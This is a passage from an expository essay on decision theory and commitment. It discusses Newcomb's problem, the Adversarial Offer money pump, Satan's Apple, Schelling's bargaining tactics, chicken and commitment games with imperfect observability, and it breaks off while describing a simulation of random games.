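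An EDT agent, however, can still gain by dropping the second box after the prediction. Suppose the predictor has made its prediction and left both boxes under a cloth. If the agent now throws the second box away without looking under the cloth, this is strong evidence that the predictor expected it to, and so that the first box is full. By EDT, dropping the box is still worth $979,000. A CDT agent in the same position would count it as a loss of $1,000.

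| When the agent drops the second box | CDT | EDT, opaque first box | EDT, transparent first box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Gains $979,000 | No difference | Gains $979,000 |
| After the prediction, before looking | Loses $1,000 | No difference | Gains $979,000 |
| After looking | Loses $1,000 | Does not arise | Loses $1,000 |

Under CDT, an agent should therefore remove the option before the prediction is made, while it can still influence the prediction. Under EDT, it should do so before the observation, while its action can still provide evidence about the prediction.

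An agent can miss its deadline for dropping the second box without seeing inside the opaque one. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show whose oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her friends in the audience have just been scoffing at someone who took one box. Neal observes that she can infer that the oracle expects philosophers to two-box and has left her opaque box empty. This inference tells her as much as looking inside the box would. An EDT agent in her position would have to drop the second box before making it.

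Meacham relays a betting case in which only the EDT agent needs help. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose that bet. Whichever it hears, the EDT agent bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs less. It can therefore expect to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to make $7.

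Before hearing any forecasts, the EDT agent also thinks the Yankees are the better bet, and giving up the right to bet on the Red Sox would be worth $14 to it. Once it has heard a forecast, it no longer wants to give up that right for that game.

For EDT, the counterpart to a prediction made before birth is Meacham's example of an agent whose first beliefs include what is in the boxes. This agent never expects one-boxing to make it rich, so it never wants to drop the second box.

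### Leaving a deposit

An agent with no lake nearby could make the second box costly to take, as with the $2,000 contract. Suppose it hands $1,001 to a third party, who will return it only if the agent one-boxes. Its net winnings are then:

| | First box full | First box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, deposit returned | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing, deposit lost | $999,999 | −$1 |

One-boxing is now better by $1 in each column, so CDT and EDT agents will both take only the first box, even if they can see inside it. An agent that does so wins the same amount as if it had dropped the second box, apart from any fees or lost interest.

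The deadlines are also the same. A CDT agent has to leave the deposit before the prediction, and an EDT agent facing transparent boxes has to leave it before looking. The agent must also forecast its own behaviour correctly. A naive EDT agent that expects to one-box on seeing a full box thinks it can get the million without a deposit, so it refuses to pay even a small fee. A sophisticated EDT agent realises that without a deposit it will take both boxes, and that the predictor will expect this.

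A margin of $1 is also fairly small. If the third party takes a year to return the money, an agent that values $1,001 next year at less than $1,000 today will still take the second box. A good predictor would foresee this and leave the first box empty. A larger deposit would solve the problem, but the agent has to judge how large it should be, as the diner did with the fine on hamburgers.

### If the prediction might still be to come

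Suppose a CDT agent assigns probability *t* to the predictor not having examined it yet. The expected gain from dropping the second box is then *t*(2*R* − 1)*M* − *K*. With an accuracy of 0.99, this is positive if *t* is above roughly 0.1%, so an agent that is almost sure it has already been examined should often drop the box anyway.

Similar uncertainty at the moment of choice can make dropping the box unnecessary. If the predictor might wait to see what the agent does before filling the first box, one-boxing costs *K* for certain and gains *M* with the probability the agent assigns to the predictor waiting. It is worthwhile if that probability is above *K*/*M*, or 0.1%, the threshold given in EPFL's *Newcomb's Paradox Resolved! Paper to appear in Theory and Decision*. In Nick Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, the predictor moves first only about half the time and otherwise waits. Leaving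 aside a second forecaster that Bostrom adds, one-boxing is $499,000 better by CDT, so a CDT agent will leave the $1,000 alone without first dropping the second box.

Neal argues that any agent facing a nearly perfect predictor should be uncertain in much this way. A predictor can't be right 99.99% of the time by sorting people into categories, because someone's choice may depend on which memory surfaces or whether their pencil breaks. It would have to simulate the person's thoughts in detail. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On that view, the simulated person is also conscious and can't tell that they aren't the original.

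Someone deliberating about the boxes could therefore be either person. If they are the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the real box, which is worth $1,000,000 to the original. If they are the original, one-boxing costs $1,000. With equal chances of each, one-boxing comes out ahead by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

This CDT calculation doesn't use the predictor's accuracy. EDT also recommends one-boxing, by almost twice the margin if the predictor is nearly perfect, because it treats each person's choice as evidence that the other will choose the same way. CDT recommends one-boxing even if the chances are unequal, as long as the probability of being the simulation is above *K*/(*M* + *K*), which is again about 0.1%.

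The argument requires the simulated person to care how much the original wins. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for them not to care, because their thoughts are nearly identical and neither can be sure which one they are. But a simulated person who cared only about their own fate would have nothing to gain from either choice, so they should decide as if they were the original, and CDT would again recommend two-boxing.

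A CDT agent can therefore leave the second box where it is if it cares what the original wins and thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that it is the predictor's simulation. In one of Neal's variants, dropping the box would even lose the agent eight cents on average. The predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and the agent can choose at random. Its best policy is to one-box with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns eight cents more on average than one-boxing every time, as it would have to do without the second box.

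Neal doesn't extend the argument to predictors that work from categories, because they don't simulate anyone. He regards simulating a human being as far beyond present technology, so any two-boxer who met a real predictor today would still have a reason to drop the second box in advance, as long as the predictor would notice.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* goes further than Neal, suggesting that an agent might think it could be the prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation, because something guaranteed to act exactly as the agent does may count as a copy of it for this purpose. The paper models a 0.75-accurate predictor as tossing a coin. On heads, the predictor fills the first box at random, and on tails, it simulates the agent and acts on the result. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities in such cases, and the two main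 methods give the agent a 1/4 or a 1/3 chance of being the simulation. Both are far above 0.1%, so CDT favours one-boxing, by about $249,000 or $333,000 respectively.

The paper proves that if the predictor's response varies smoothly with the agent's policy, there are beliefs about being a copy under which CDT permits the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. If the response can jump suddenly, there is at least one problem where no reasonable beliefs of this kind have that effect. The proof shows that suitable beliefs exist, but not that an agent ought to hold them. Someone whose predictor simulates their thoughts in detail has good reason to wonder whether they are the simulation. Someone whose predictor consults a church membership list has much less reason to wonder whether they are a copy, and if they are a two-boxer, they should still drop the second box before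 the prediction is made.

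## Paying to be kept from a later offer

In the cases so far, a CDT agent drops the second box to influence a predictor that has not yet acted. But the agent may also pay to remove an option when the prediction is already fixed, nobody will react to what it does, and its preferences will stay the same. It pays because it expects that tomorrow it will make a choice it now considers a bad bet.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

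In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a problem they call the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer knows this. The buyer has no coin or other random device that the seller can't predict.

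Whichever box the buyer takes, the seller has probably predicted that choice and left the box empty. The chance that it holds $3 is 0.25, so it is worth $0.75 on average, $0.25 less than the buyer pays. An EDT agent treats buying a box as evidence that the box is empty, so it buys nothing.

A CDT agent treats yesterday's prediction as fixed and assigns each box a probability of being full that doesn't depend on what it does now. Let *l*, *r* and *n* be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would buy the left box, the right box or nothing.

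1. The left box is full with probability *r* + *n*, and the right box with probability *l* + *n*.
2. Since *l* + *r* + *n* = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + *n*.
3. Two numbers that add up to 1 or more cannot both be below ½.

However the agent divides its probabilities, it therefore values at least one box at $1.50 or more. It expects to gain at least $0.50 by paying $1 for that box, so it always buys. Once it has paid, it knows which box it took and thinks the seller probably foresaw this, so it now agrees with her view and would rather have its dollar back.

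### Paying on Monday

In a longer version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer for $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether the buyer will pay, and the buyer's answer can't change what is in the boxes.

A CDT buyer knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday, though it may not know which. Because it isn't choosing a box yet, it forecasts the purchase as it would any other event, including the correlation between what it will buy and what the seller expected. It therefore expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday and pays $0.20 to avoid the loss.

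| Course of action | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay on Monday | Loses $0.20 for certain |
| Refuse on Monday, buy a box on Tuesday | Gains $2 or loses $1, and loses $0.25 on average |
| Refuse on Monday, buy nothing on Tuesday | Loses nothing |

The buyer was free to decline both offers, as in the last row, and doing so would have cost it nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the result a Dutch book, a set of deals that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss.

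Once the prediction in Newcomb's problem is fixed, a CDT agent wants to keep the second box because taking it is sure to add $1,000. Buying from the seller, however, makes money only if she failed to foresee the purchase, and loses money otherwise.

In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) blames losses like this on the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, which permits them to ignore connections that an observer can see. The buyer takes that perspective on Tuesday and the observer's on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an EDT agent would also pay on Monday if it knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday. The problem therefore comes from Tuesday's purchase.

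Adding an option could protect the buyer more cheaply than removing one. Suppose the seller allows returns on Tuesday for a small fee. A sophisticated CDT buyer foresees that it would return any box it bought and lose the fee, so it avoids any loss by not buying.

The buyer would gain little from being able to commit on Monday to a specific choice on Tuesday, which Oesterheld and Conitzer assume it can't do. If it could, committing to a particular box would be an act taken after the prediction was fixed, and by the three steps above CDT would value one such commitment at $0.50 or more. That is more than the value of committing to buy nothing, so the buyer would commit to a purchase and lose $0.25 on average. It decides better when it can only accept or cancel the whole offer, because then it has to forecast which box it will choose.

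### What a causal decision theorist can reply

The seller doesn't need to predict a CDT agent very accurately, which weakens the reply that no seller could predict one well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put any amount between $2 and about $2.22 in each box she expects the buyer to leave, and the buyer will still buy and lose money on average. Most people are at least this predictable in rock-paper-scissors, which has a similar structure. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

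A buyer could be unpredictable by tossing a coin, but a buyer who follows CDT never strictly prefers to toss one, and the seller could empty both boxes if she saw the buyer take out the coin. A buyer that is a deterministic computer program can't make itself unpredictable in this way to a seller who has read its code.

A defender of CDT could also accept the loss and argue that an agent's perspective naturally changes over time, as it does in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant this for Newcomb's problem, where the agent loses its influence over the first box at a definite moment. But no such change happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the prediction has already been made on both days and the buyer learns nothing overnight.

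In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT tells anyone to buy a box. The argument for buying uses the probabilities the agent had before it made up its mind. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an option must still look best to an agent that has settled on it, and this isn't true of buying the left box, buying the right box or buying neither. An agent that has settled on one box thinks the other is probably full, and an agent that has settled on neither thinks both are probably full. The agent should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't predict what an undecided agent will end up doing, the box the agent takes is as likely to be full as empty, so the agent gains $0.50 on average and has no reason to pay on Monday to avoid the offer.

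If she can foresee this, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, though he can understand someone who says that rationality doesn't settle the matter. Either way, he thinks it is fine to pay the $0.20 on Monday to protect yourself from an irrational purchase on Tuesday, if you know you are inclined to make one. This is a good answer for a buyer that can surprise the seller, but it leaves unclear what a program should do on Tuesday if the seller has read its code.

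Others might revise the theory. An agent could follow on Tuesday whatever policy it would have committed to on Monday. It would then refuse to pay the $0.20, since buying nothing is a better policy than paying, but it would still buy a box and lose money on average. A more cautious agent could assign the probabilities in several ways and judge each purchase by the least favourable assignment. It would buy neither box and still two-box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this approach worth considering, although it gives up the idea that an agent has a single set of probabilities.

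They also take their case to support one-boxing theories such as EDT, which never recommend buying. But Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a problem with several choices over time in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and argues that for almost any two theories, some problems favour one and some favour the other. EDT also predictably does worse than CDT in the ten baseball games, though there a predictor tells the agent something new before each bet.

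### Satan's Apple

An agent can want its later options removed even if no one is predicting anything. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that she has decided about every piece within an hour. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

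Taking piece 37 is better for Eve whatever she does with the other pieces. If she takes only finitely many of the others, one more won't make her leave the Garden, and she gets more apple. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave anyway, and she still gets more apple. The same argument applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and loses the Garden, although she would have kept it by taking none.

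Eve can avoid expulsion if she binds herself at the start, for example to taking the first million pieces and no more, or if she has someone throw the rest of the apple away. But no number is the best place to stop, because one more piece would always be better. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that the question of which plan she should choose has no answer, and that the plans can only be ranked, with each larger finite number better than the one before. This gives her no reason to put off binding herself, since stopping at any finite number is better than expulsion.

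A plan she can revise doesn't help. Suppose she declares that she will stop at a million, and Satan holds out the next piece. Her declaration hasn't changed what the piece is worth or what will happen if she eats it. If she thinks taking it won't influence her later choices, the original argument still applies and she takes it. She then has the same reason to take the one after.

The argument requires Eve to believe that her choice about one piece doesn't influence her choices about the others. If she thought that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the others, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that without such influence, reason requires her to take every piece. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with an infinite row of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and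 caring only about Eve. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should tell her to take piece 37. An EDT advisor might tell her to refuse it, because doing so would be evidence that similar advisors were doing the same. As causal decision theorists, Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning.

They conclude that being able to bind oneself can save even a perfectly rational agent whose values, unlike those of Ulysses, never change.

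The binding has to be extremely reliable, though. In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with observing that even tiny chances of failure defeat it if they are independent. Suppose Eve has resolved to stop, but at each later piece she has one chance in ten million of giving in. She has about a 37% chance of getting through the first ten million pieces without a lapse. But infinitely many pieces follow, and she will lapse about once in every ten million of them, so with probability 1 she ends up taking infinitely many.

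Eve comes to ruin because she faces a new risk with each piece. If someone throws the rest of the apple into a lake, and there is one chance in a million that Satan can fish it out, Eve's risk of losing the Garden is at most one in a million. A resolution could work equally well if her chance of giving in fell fast enough. If that chance started at one in ten million and halved with each piece, the expected number of lapses over the whole series would be two in ten million.

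Independent chances can also work in an agent's favour. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he never has a reason to prefer either. An ordinary intention to say "1" can still be enough for him to win. Even if it gave him only a one in ten million chance of saying "1" each time, independently of the other times, he would be certain to win.

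It is debatable how much Eve's case shows about finite agents. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, point out that agents like her can be led into a sure loss although their preferences have no obvious defect. They examine binding and other solutions, and conclude that if these fail, arguments that infer irrationality from a sure loss are invalid. Arntzenius and colleagues limit their conclusion to infinite cases, so it doesn't directly help the buyer who pays on Monday, who has only two decisions to make.

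### The later self as another agent

Ahmed's Newcomb insurance is another problem with only two decisions. It starts as a Newcomb problem with smaller sums: the transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. After choosing, but before opening the box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Backing the predictor wins $25 or loses $75, and betting against it wins $75 or loses $25. The combined payoffs are:

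| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, then back the predictor | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, then bet against it | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, then back the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, then bet against it | $175 | −$25 |

Backing a predictor of accuracy *R* is worth 100*R* − 75 dollars, so an agent should do so if *R* is above 0.75. A sophisticated CDT agent knows this when it chooses its boxes. It one-boxes if it thinks the predictor probably expected that, and otherwise two-boxes. Either way, it would have been $50 better off doing the opposite at both stages, whatever the predictor expected. In each column, the first row is $50 below the last, and the third is $50 below the second.

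Two-boxers often criticize one-boxers for knowingly passing up an extra $1,000. Ahmed argues that a CDT agent here knowingly passes up $50, so two-boxers can't fairly make that criticism. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the criticism is fair against a single act but not against a sequence. At each stage, an agent controls only what it does then, and it should treat its future acts like those of another agent. If two prisoners inform on each other, they would have done better if both had kept quiet, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, the CDT agent can't bring about the better pair of choices at any single stage.

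Neal objects instead that no ordinary predictor could run this game. An agent that tries to choose a whole plan will keep changing its mind. If it leans towards one-boxing, the opaque box is probably full, so it would do better to two-box and bet against the predictor. But if it leans towards that, the box is probably empty and one-boxing looks better. Its final choice may depend on a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair, so even 80% accuracy would require simulating its thoughts in detail. With such a simulation, Neal argues, CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing and betting on the predictor, for nearly $125. His objection is weaker for a sophisticated agent, which already knows how it will bet and doesn't have this trouble settling on a choice.

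If Schwarz is right about future acts, paying to remove your own later option is no more incoherent than paying to remove someone else's. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer's wife answers the seller on Monday. The couple share a bank account, hold the same beliefs and both follow CDT. She pays the $0.20 because she expects her husband to buy a box, and nobody would call her inconsistent. On Schwarz's view, a buyer who pays on Monday himself is in the same position. His plan for Tuesday is then at most a forecast of what someone else will do, so it can't replace the payment.

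The buyer is right on Monday to distrust its Tuesday self, because on Monday it considers how well the seller predicts and on Tuesday it ignores this. But in Newcomb insurance, the earlier self is the one to distrust, because it chooses its boxes without regard to what that choice reveals about the prediction. The later self does consider this when it bets.

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* gives a version that shows how much money an agent could lose by trusting the wrong self. The transparent box holds $10, and the opaque one holds either $50 or a $50 debt. The predictor is right with probability 0.9, and the agent at first thinks the money and the debt are equally likely. It takes both boxes and bets on the predictor, which guarantees a loss of $15, although one-boxing and betting against the predictor would have guaranteed a gain of $25.

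Suppose the agent could prevent its later self from backing the predictor. Without this restriction, it is sure to lose $15. By its initial probabilities, taking both boxes and betting against the predictor is worth $35 on average, so it would pay up to $50 for the restriction. Once it has taken both boxes, however, a debt is nine times as likely as the money, and the same plan is worth −$45. An agent that acts on its initial probabilities would therefore exchange a sure loss of $15 for an average loss of $45.

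Binding a later choice can leave an agent worse off even when it is free. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds to Ahmed's game the option of letting a fair coin choose the boxes. The predictor can foresee the agent's choice but not the toss. On the version of CDT he favours, an agent that decides both stages at once should toss the coin and bet against the predictor, for an average of $75. An agent that faces the stages separately can one-box, bet on the predictor and collect $125. Schwarz concludes that an agent able to bind its later choice in this game should not do so.

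Spencer thinks the comparison with two prisoners excuses the sure loss in his insurance game, since each self chooses reasonably given what the other will do. He denies that it excuses the loss in a case he calls Two Rooms. Room 1 pays $35. Room 2 has an envelope holding $40 and two boxes, A and B, that hold $100 between them. A very reliable predictor has put the whole $100 in B if it expected the agent to take A, the whole $100 in A if it expected B, and $50 in each if it expected the envelope. By CDT, the values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more and the agent never takes the envelope. The box it takes is nearly always empty. The agent foresees this, so it chooses Room 1 and gives up a certain $40 for $35.

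The two selves have no conflict of interest here. If the agent thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in A or B, both selves value every plan that goes through Room 2 at $40 or more. The earlier self avoids the room only because it can predict what kind of choice it will make there. Spencer thinks the earlier self is right to protect itself, and that the mistake is being disposed to leave the envelope behind.

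## Removing an option where another player can see it

The buyer who pays on Monday distrusts what it will do on Tuesday. But an agent can also gain by removing an option that its later self would use sensibly, if someone else sees the removal and responds to it. That observer may be the predictor in Newcomb's problem, or a rival, customer or enemy with their own interests.

Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* that each side in a negotiation gives way when it believes the other won't. A negotiator who is free to concede can therefore expect pressure to do so. If he visibly loses that freedom, the other side must choose between his terms and no deal, so the loss can strengthen his position.

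Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and the seller knows it. If he says he will pay at most $16,000, she has no reason to believe him. But if he is acting for a board of directors that has authorized only $16,000 and can't meet again for months, he is unable to pay more. If she would rather have $16,000 than lose the sale, she accepts.

The buyer could instead bet someone $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes a higher price costly without ruling it out, and Schelling noticed a weakness in it. The seller can offer the other bettor a small sum to release the buyer. If the bettor refuses, she can threaten to sell for $16,000, which would leave him with nothing. She couldn't use this tactic on a board that isn't meeting.

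The best-known example is an army that burns the bridge behind it, which Schelling describes in *The Art of Commitment*. An enemy who thinks the army would rather retreat than fight may keep advancing until it retreats. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to decide whether to attack opponents who can only fight back. The Greek general Xenophon placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine to deter an attack. When he had to attack a hill himself, he left its defenders a way to escape.

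Retreat was a reasonable option for the army, and if the enemy attacks anyway, the soldiers will wish they still had the bridge. Burning it helps only by making an attack less likely.

### Chicken without a steering wheel

Two drivers, Ann and Ben, speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and least wants to crash. In this table, Ann's payoff comes first:

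| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Ann goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. This game has three. In one, Ann goes straight and Ben swerves, and in another they do the reverse. In the third, both choose at random. If Ben swerves with probability *q*, Ann gets 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q* by swerving and 4*q* by going straight. These are equal when *q* is 2/3, and the same holds for Ben. So each swerves two times in three and gets 8/3 on average, or about 2.67, and they crash one time in nine.

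Now suppose Ann pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where Ben can see it. *Strategic moves and commitment* treats this as a new two-stage game in which Ann throws away the wheel and then Ben responds. Only the bottom row of the table is left. Ben gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so he swerves and Ann gets 4.

She gains 2 if she would otherwise have swerved for Ben, about 1.33 if they would both have chosen at random, and nothing if Ben would have swerved anyway.

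### When the other driver doesn't see it, doubts it or does the same

Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks. Schelling mentions these signs along with the time locks on bank vaults. A robber gains nothing by threatening someone who can't open the door, but he will still make the threat if he doesn't know they can't open it.

If Ben doesn't see the wheel go, he does whatever he would have done before. Suppose he was going to swerve two times in three. Ann, who can now only go straight, averages 4 × 2/3, or 2.67, the same as before. The chance of a crash has risen from one in nine to one in three, but she also gets 4 often enough to make up for it. Ben's average falls to 1.33. If he was always going to go straight, Ann gets 0 instead of the 2 she would have received by swerving.

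Ben might see a wheel fly past and suspect that it is a spare. Let *s* be his probability that Ann will go straight. He expects 3 − *s* from swerving and 4(1 − *s*) from going straight, so he swerves if *s* is above 1/3. Ann therefore doesn't have to convince him completely. If the crash were worth −97 to him instead of 0, any chance above 1% that she couldn't swerve would be enough.

Ben has a reason to avoid finding out. Schelling points out that a person who can't receive messages has an advantage, because no one can deter him by announcing a commitment. But the other side has to know that he can't be reached before it commits itself. If Ann throws the wheel away believing that Ben is watching when his eyes are closed, he won't know that he has to swerve, and they will both be killed.

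Both drivers in chicken may also throw away their steering wheels, in which case they are certain to crash. Schelling imagines a similar failure between two people bargaining by letter. Each signs a binding final offer before receiving the other's, and if the offers are incompatible, there is no sale.

Suppose Ann and Ben decide simultaneously whether to throw out their wheels, then see what the other has done. If both keep them, they play the random equilibrium for 2.67 each. The first decision is now a game of chicken itself:

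| | Ben keeps his wheel | Ben throws it out |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps her wheel | 2.67, 2.67 | 2, 4 |
| Ann throws it out | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game also has an equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random. Each throws out the wheel with probability 2/5 and gets 2.4 on average, less than if the wheels couldn't be removed. The chance of a crash rises from 11% to 20%. Being able to remove an option helps Ann if only she can do it, or if she can do it first, but it can hurt both drivers if they have the same opportunity.

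### A slightly unreliable view

Even a removal that the other player can see almost perfectly may be worthless, according to Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*. His result is easiest to follow with two firms. The first can produce a large or a medium quantity, and the second a small or a medium one. With the payoffs that Turocy (2016) uses in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, and the first firm's listed first, the game is:

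| | Second firm: small | Second firm: medium |
|---|---|---|
| First firm: large | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| First firm: medium | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If neither firm can see what the other does, the first produces a medium quantity, which pays it 1 more in each column. The second firm responds with a medium quantity too, and both get 4. But if the first firm openly installs machinery that can only make large quantities, the second firm does better with a small quantity, and the first firm gets 5.

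Now suppose the second firm relies on a report about the machinery that is wrong 1% of the time. The firms then can't settle on the first producing a large quantity and the second a small one. If the second firm were certain that the first had installed the large machinery, it would dismiss any report to the contrary as an error and produce a small quantity whatever the report said. But then the first firm should skip the large machinery and make a medium quantity, which pays 6. The second firm can work this out, so it can't be certain.

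The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomizes is the original one, where both produce medium quantities and ignore the report. Bagwell concludes that any error rate above zero eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Chicken is less vulnerable. Under Bagwell's theorem, as Huck and Müller (1998) state it in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, the noisy game has the same non-random equilibria as the game with simultaneous moves. In chicken, these include the one where Ann goes straight and Ben swerves. Ann has no reason to cheat by keeping her wheel, since she wants to go straight if Ben swerves. But the equilibrium in which Ann swerves also survives. If Ben is sure that she will swerve, he can dismiss the sight of her throwing out the wheel as a misperception, which he couldn't do with a perfect view. If she expects him to dismiss it, she will keep the wheel and swerve.

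Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomize. His game always has one that is close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. With reports that are 99% accurate, it works like this:

1. The first firm installs the large machinery with probability 0.99.
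2. A report of medium machinery is then as likely to be false (0.99 × 0.01) as true (0.01 × 0.99).
3. At even odds, the second firm does equally well with either quantity, so it is willing to randomize. It produces a small quantity about 49% of the time after such a report, and always after a report of large machinery.
4. Given these responses, the first firm expects about 4.99 from either choice, so it is willing to randomize as well.

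The first firm thus gets nearly the full 5. Because it occasionally doesn't install the large machinery, the second firm has a reason to take the report seriously. Turocy also computes a third equilibrium, in which the first firm installs the large machinery only 1% of the time. He finds that the favourable equilibrium exists as long as the reports are at least 75% accurate, and that at exactly 75% the first firm still gets 4.5 from it.

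Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium to expect. Schlag (2001) examined many models of how players might learn or evolve in this game and found that almost all allow the equilibrium without a first-mover advantage. Experiments with people have favoured van Damme and Hurkens. Huck and Müller had 120 economics students play a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. The first player wrote a choice on a sticker and sealed it in an envelope. A numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the outside of the envelope reported the choice correctly.

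| Error rate | Leaders who committed in round 1 | Leaders who committed in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With 10% noise, most leaders at first behaved in line with Bagwell's argument, but they changed with experience. In a separate ten-round session with the same noise, the number of leaders who committed rose from 3 to 9 out of 11. Followers generally believed the envelope, ignoring it in only 16 of the 212 cases where it showed a commitment, and leaders learned to rely on this. Each player had only two options, and Huck and Müller thought that with more options, play might settle somewhere between the two predictions.

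A small cost to the follower of observing the leader's action can undermine commitment as much as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, such a cost makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if the action were hidden. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to make the commitment. As in the experiment, the value of commitment returns if the players are less than perfectly rational. Someone about to burn a bridge should probably worry more about whether the enemy will send scouts than about a 1% chance that the scouts will be wrong.

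### Games in which everyone can cross out options

Removing the wheel leaves Ann with one option, but a player can also remove some options and keep several. For example, a general who has burnt a bridge can still decide how to fight. In *Commitment games*, Renou (2009) studies games with two stages. First, the players simultaneously choose which of their strategies to keep. Then they see each other's choices and play with the strategies that remain.

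Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, gives a simple example:

| | Second player: *a* | Second player: *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First player: *a* | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First player: *b* | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first player does better with *b* whatever the second does, so the second also plays *b*, and each gets 1. If the first player crosses out *b*, the second switches to *a* and each gets 2. The first player gains by giving up the better option. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with *b* as two-boxing and the second player as the predictor.

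Unlike Ben, the second player here is glad of the removal, which works because that player wants to match whatever the first does. In the prisoners' dilemma, each prisoner does better by informing, no matter what the other does, so a prisoner who visibly gives up the chance to inform is betrayed. But Renou shows that if the players face such a dilemma a fixed number of times, being able to commit to some strategies at the start can lead to an efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse.

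Players who can cross out options won't necessarily use that ability well. In Ishii's example, both players crossing out *a* is also an equilibrium. If the second player can no longer play *a*, the first gains nothing by giving up *b*. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) find the same for two-player games in which each player chooses a number from a range, such as a tax rate. Every equilibrium of the original game remains possible, and every outcome that would result if one player moved first can also occur. In some games, the players can reach an outcome that both prefer to the original equilibrium, but that outcome can usually still be improved on.

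They also find that it makes no difference in these games whether the players restrict themselves all at once or in several rounds. Ishii shows that it can matter when players choose from a short list. In one of his games, each player has five options, labelled *a* to *e*, and the only equilibrium pays 1 each. With one round of removals and no randomizing, the best they can reach is 2 each. With four rounds, they can reach 9 and 10:

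1. The first player gives up *e*.
2. The second player gives up *d* and *e*.
3. The first player gives up *c* and *d*.
4. The second player gives up everything except *a*, and both play *a*.

Taking the last step at the start would be dangerous because the first player could exploit it by playing *d* or *e*, but those options are gone by the fourth round.

Partly restricting one's own options can also backfire. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier consider a leader who can limit herself only to certain sets of actions. Depending on which sets are available, she may get less than the worst she could have got in the game without commitment.

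### How often does losing an option help?

These examples were all chosen because removing an option helps in them. One simulation instead used games with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. It found all the Nash equilibria of each game and averaged each player's payoff over them. It then deleted one of the first player's options and repeated the calculation. An increase in a player's average counted as an improvement.

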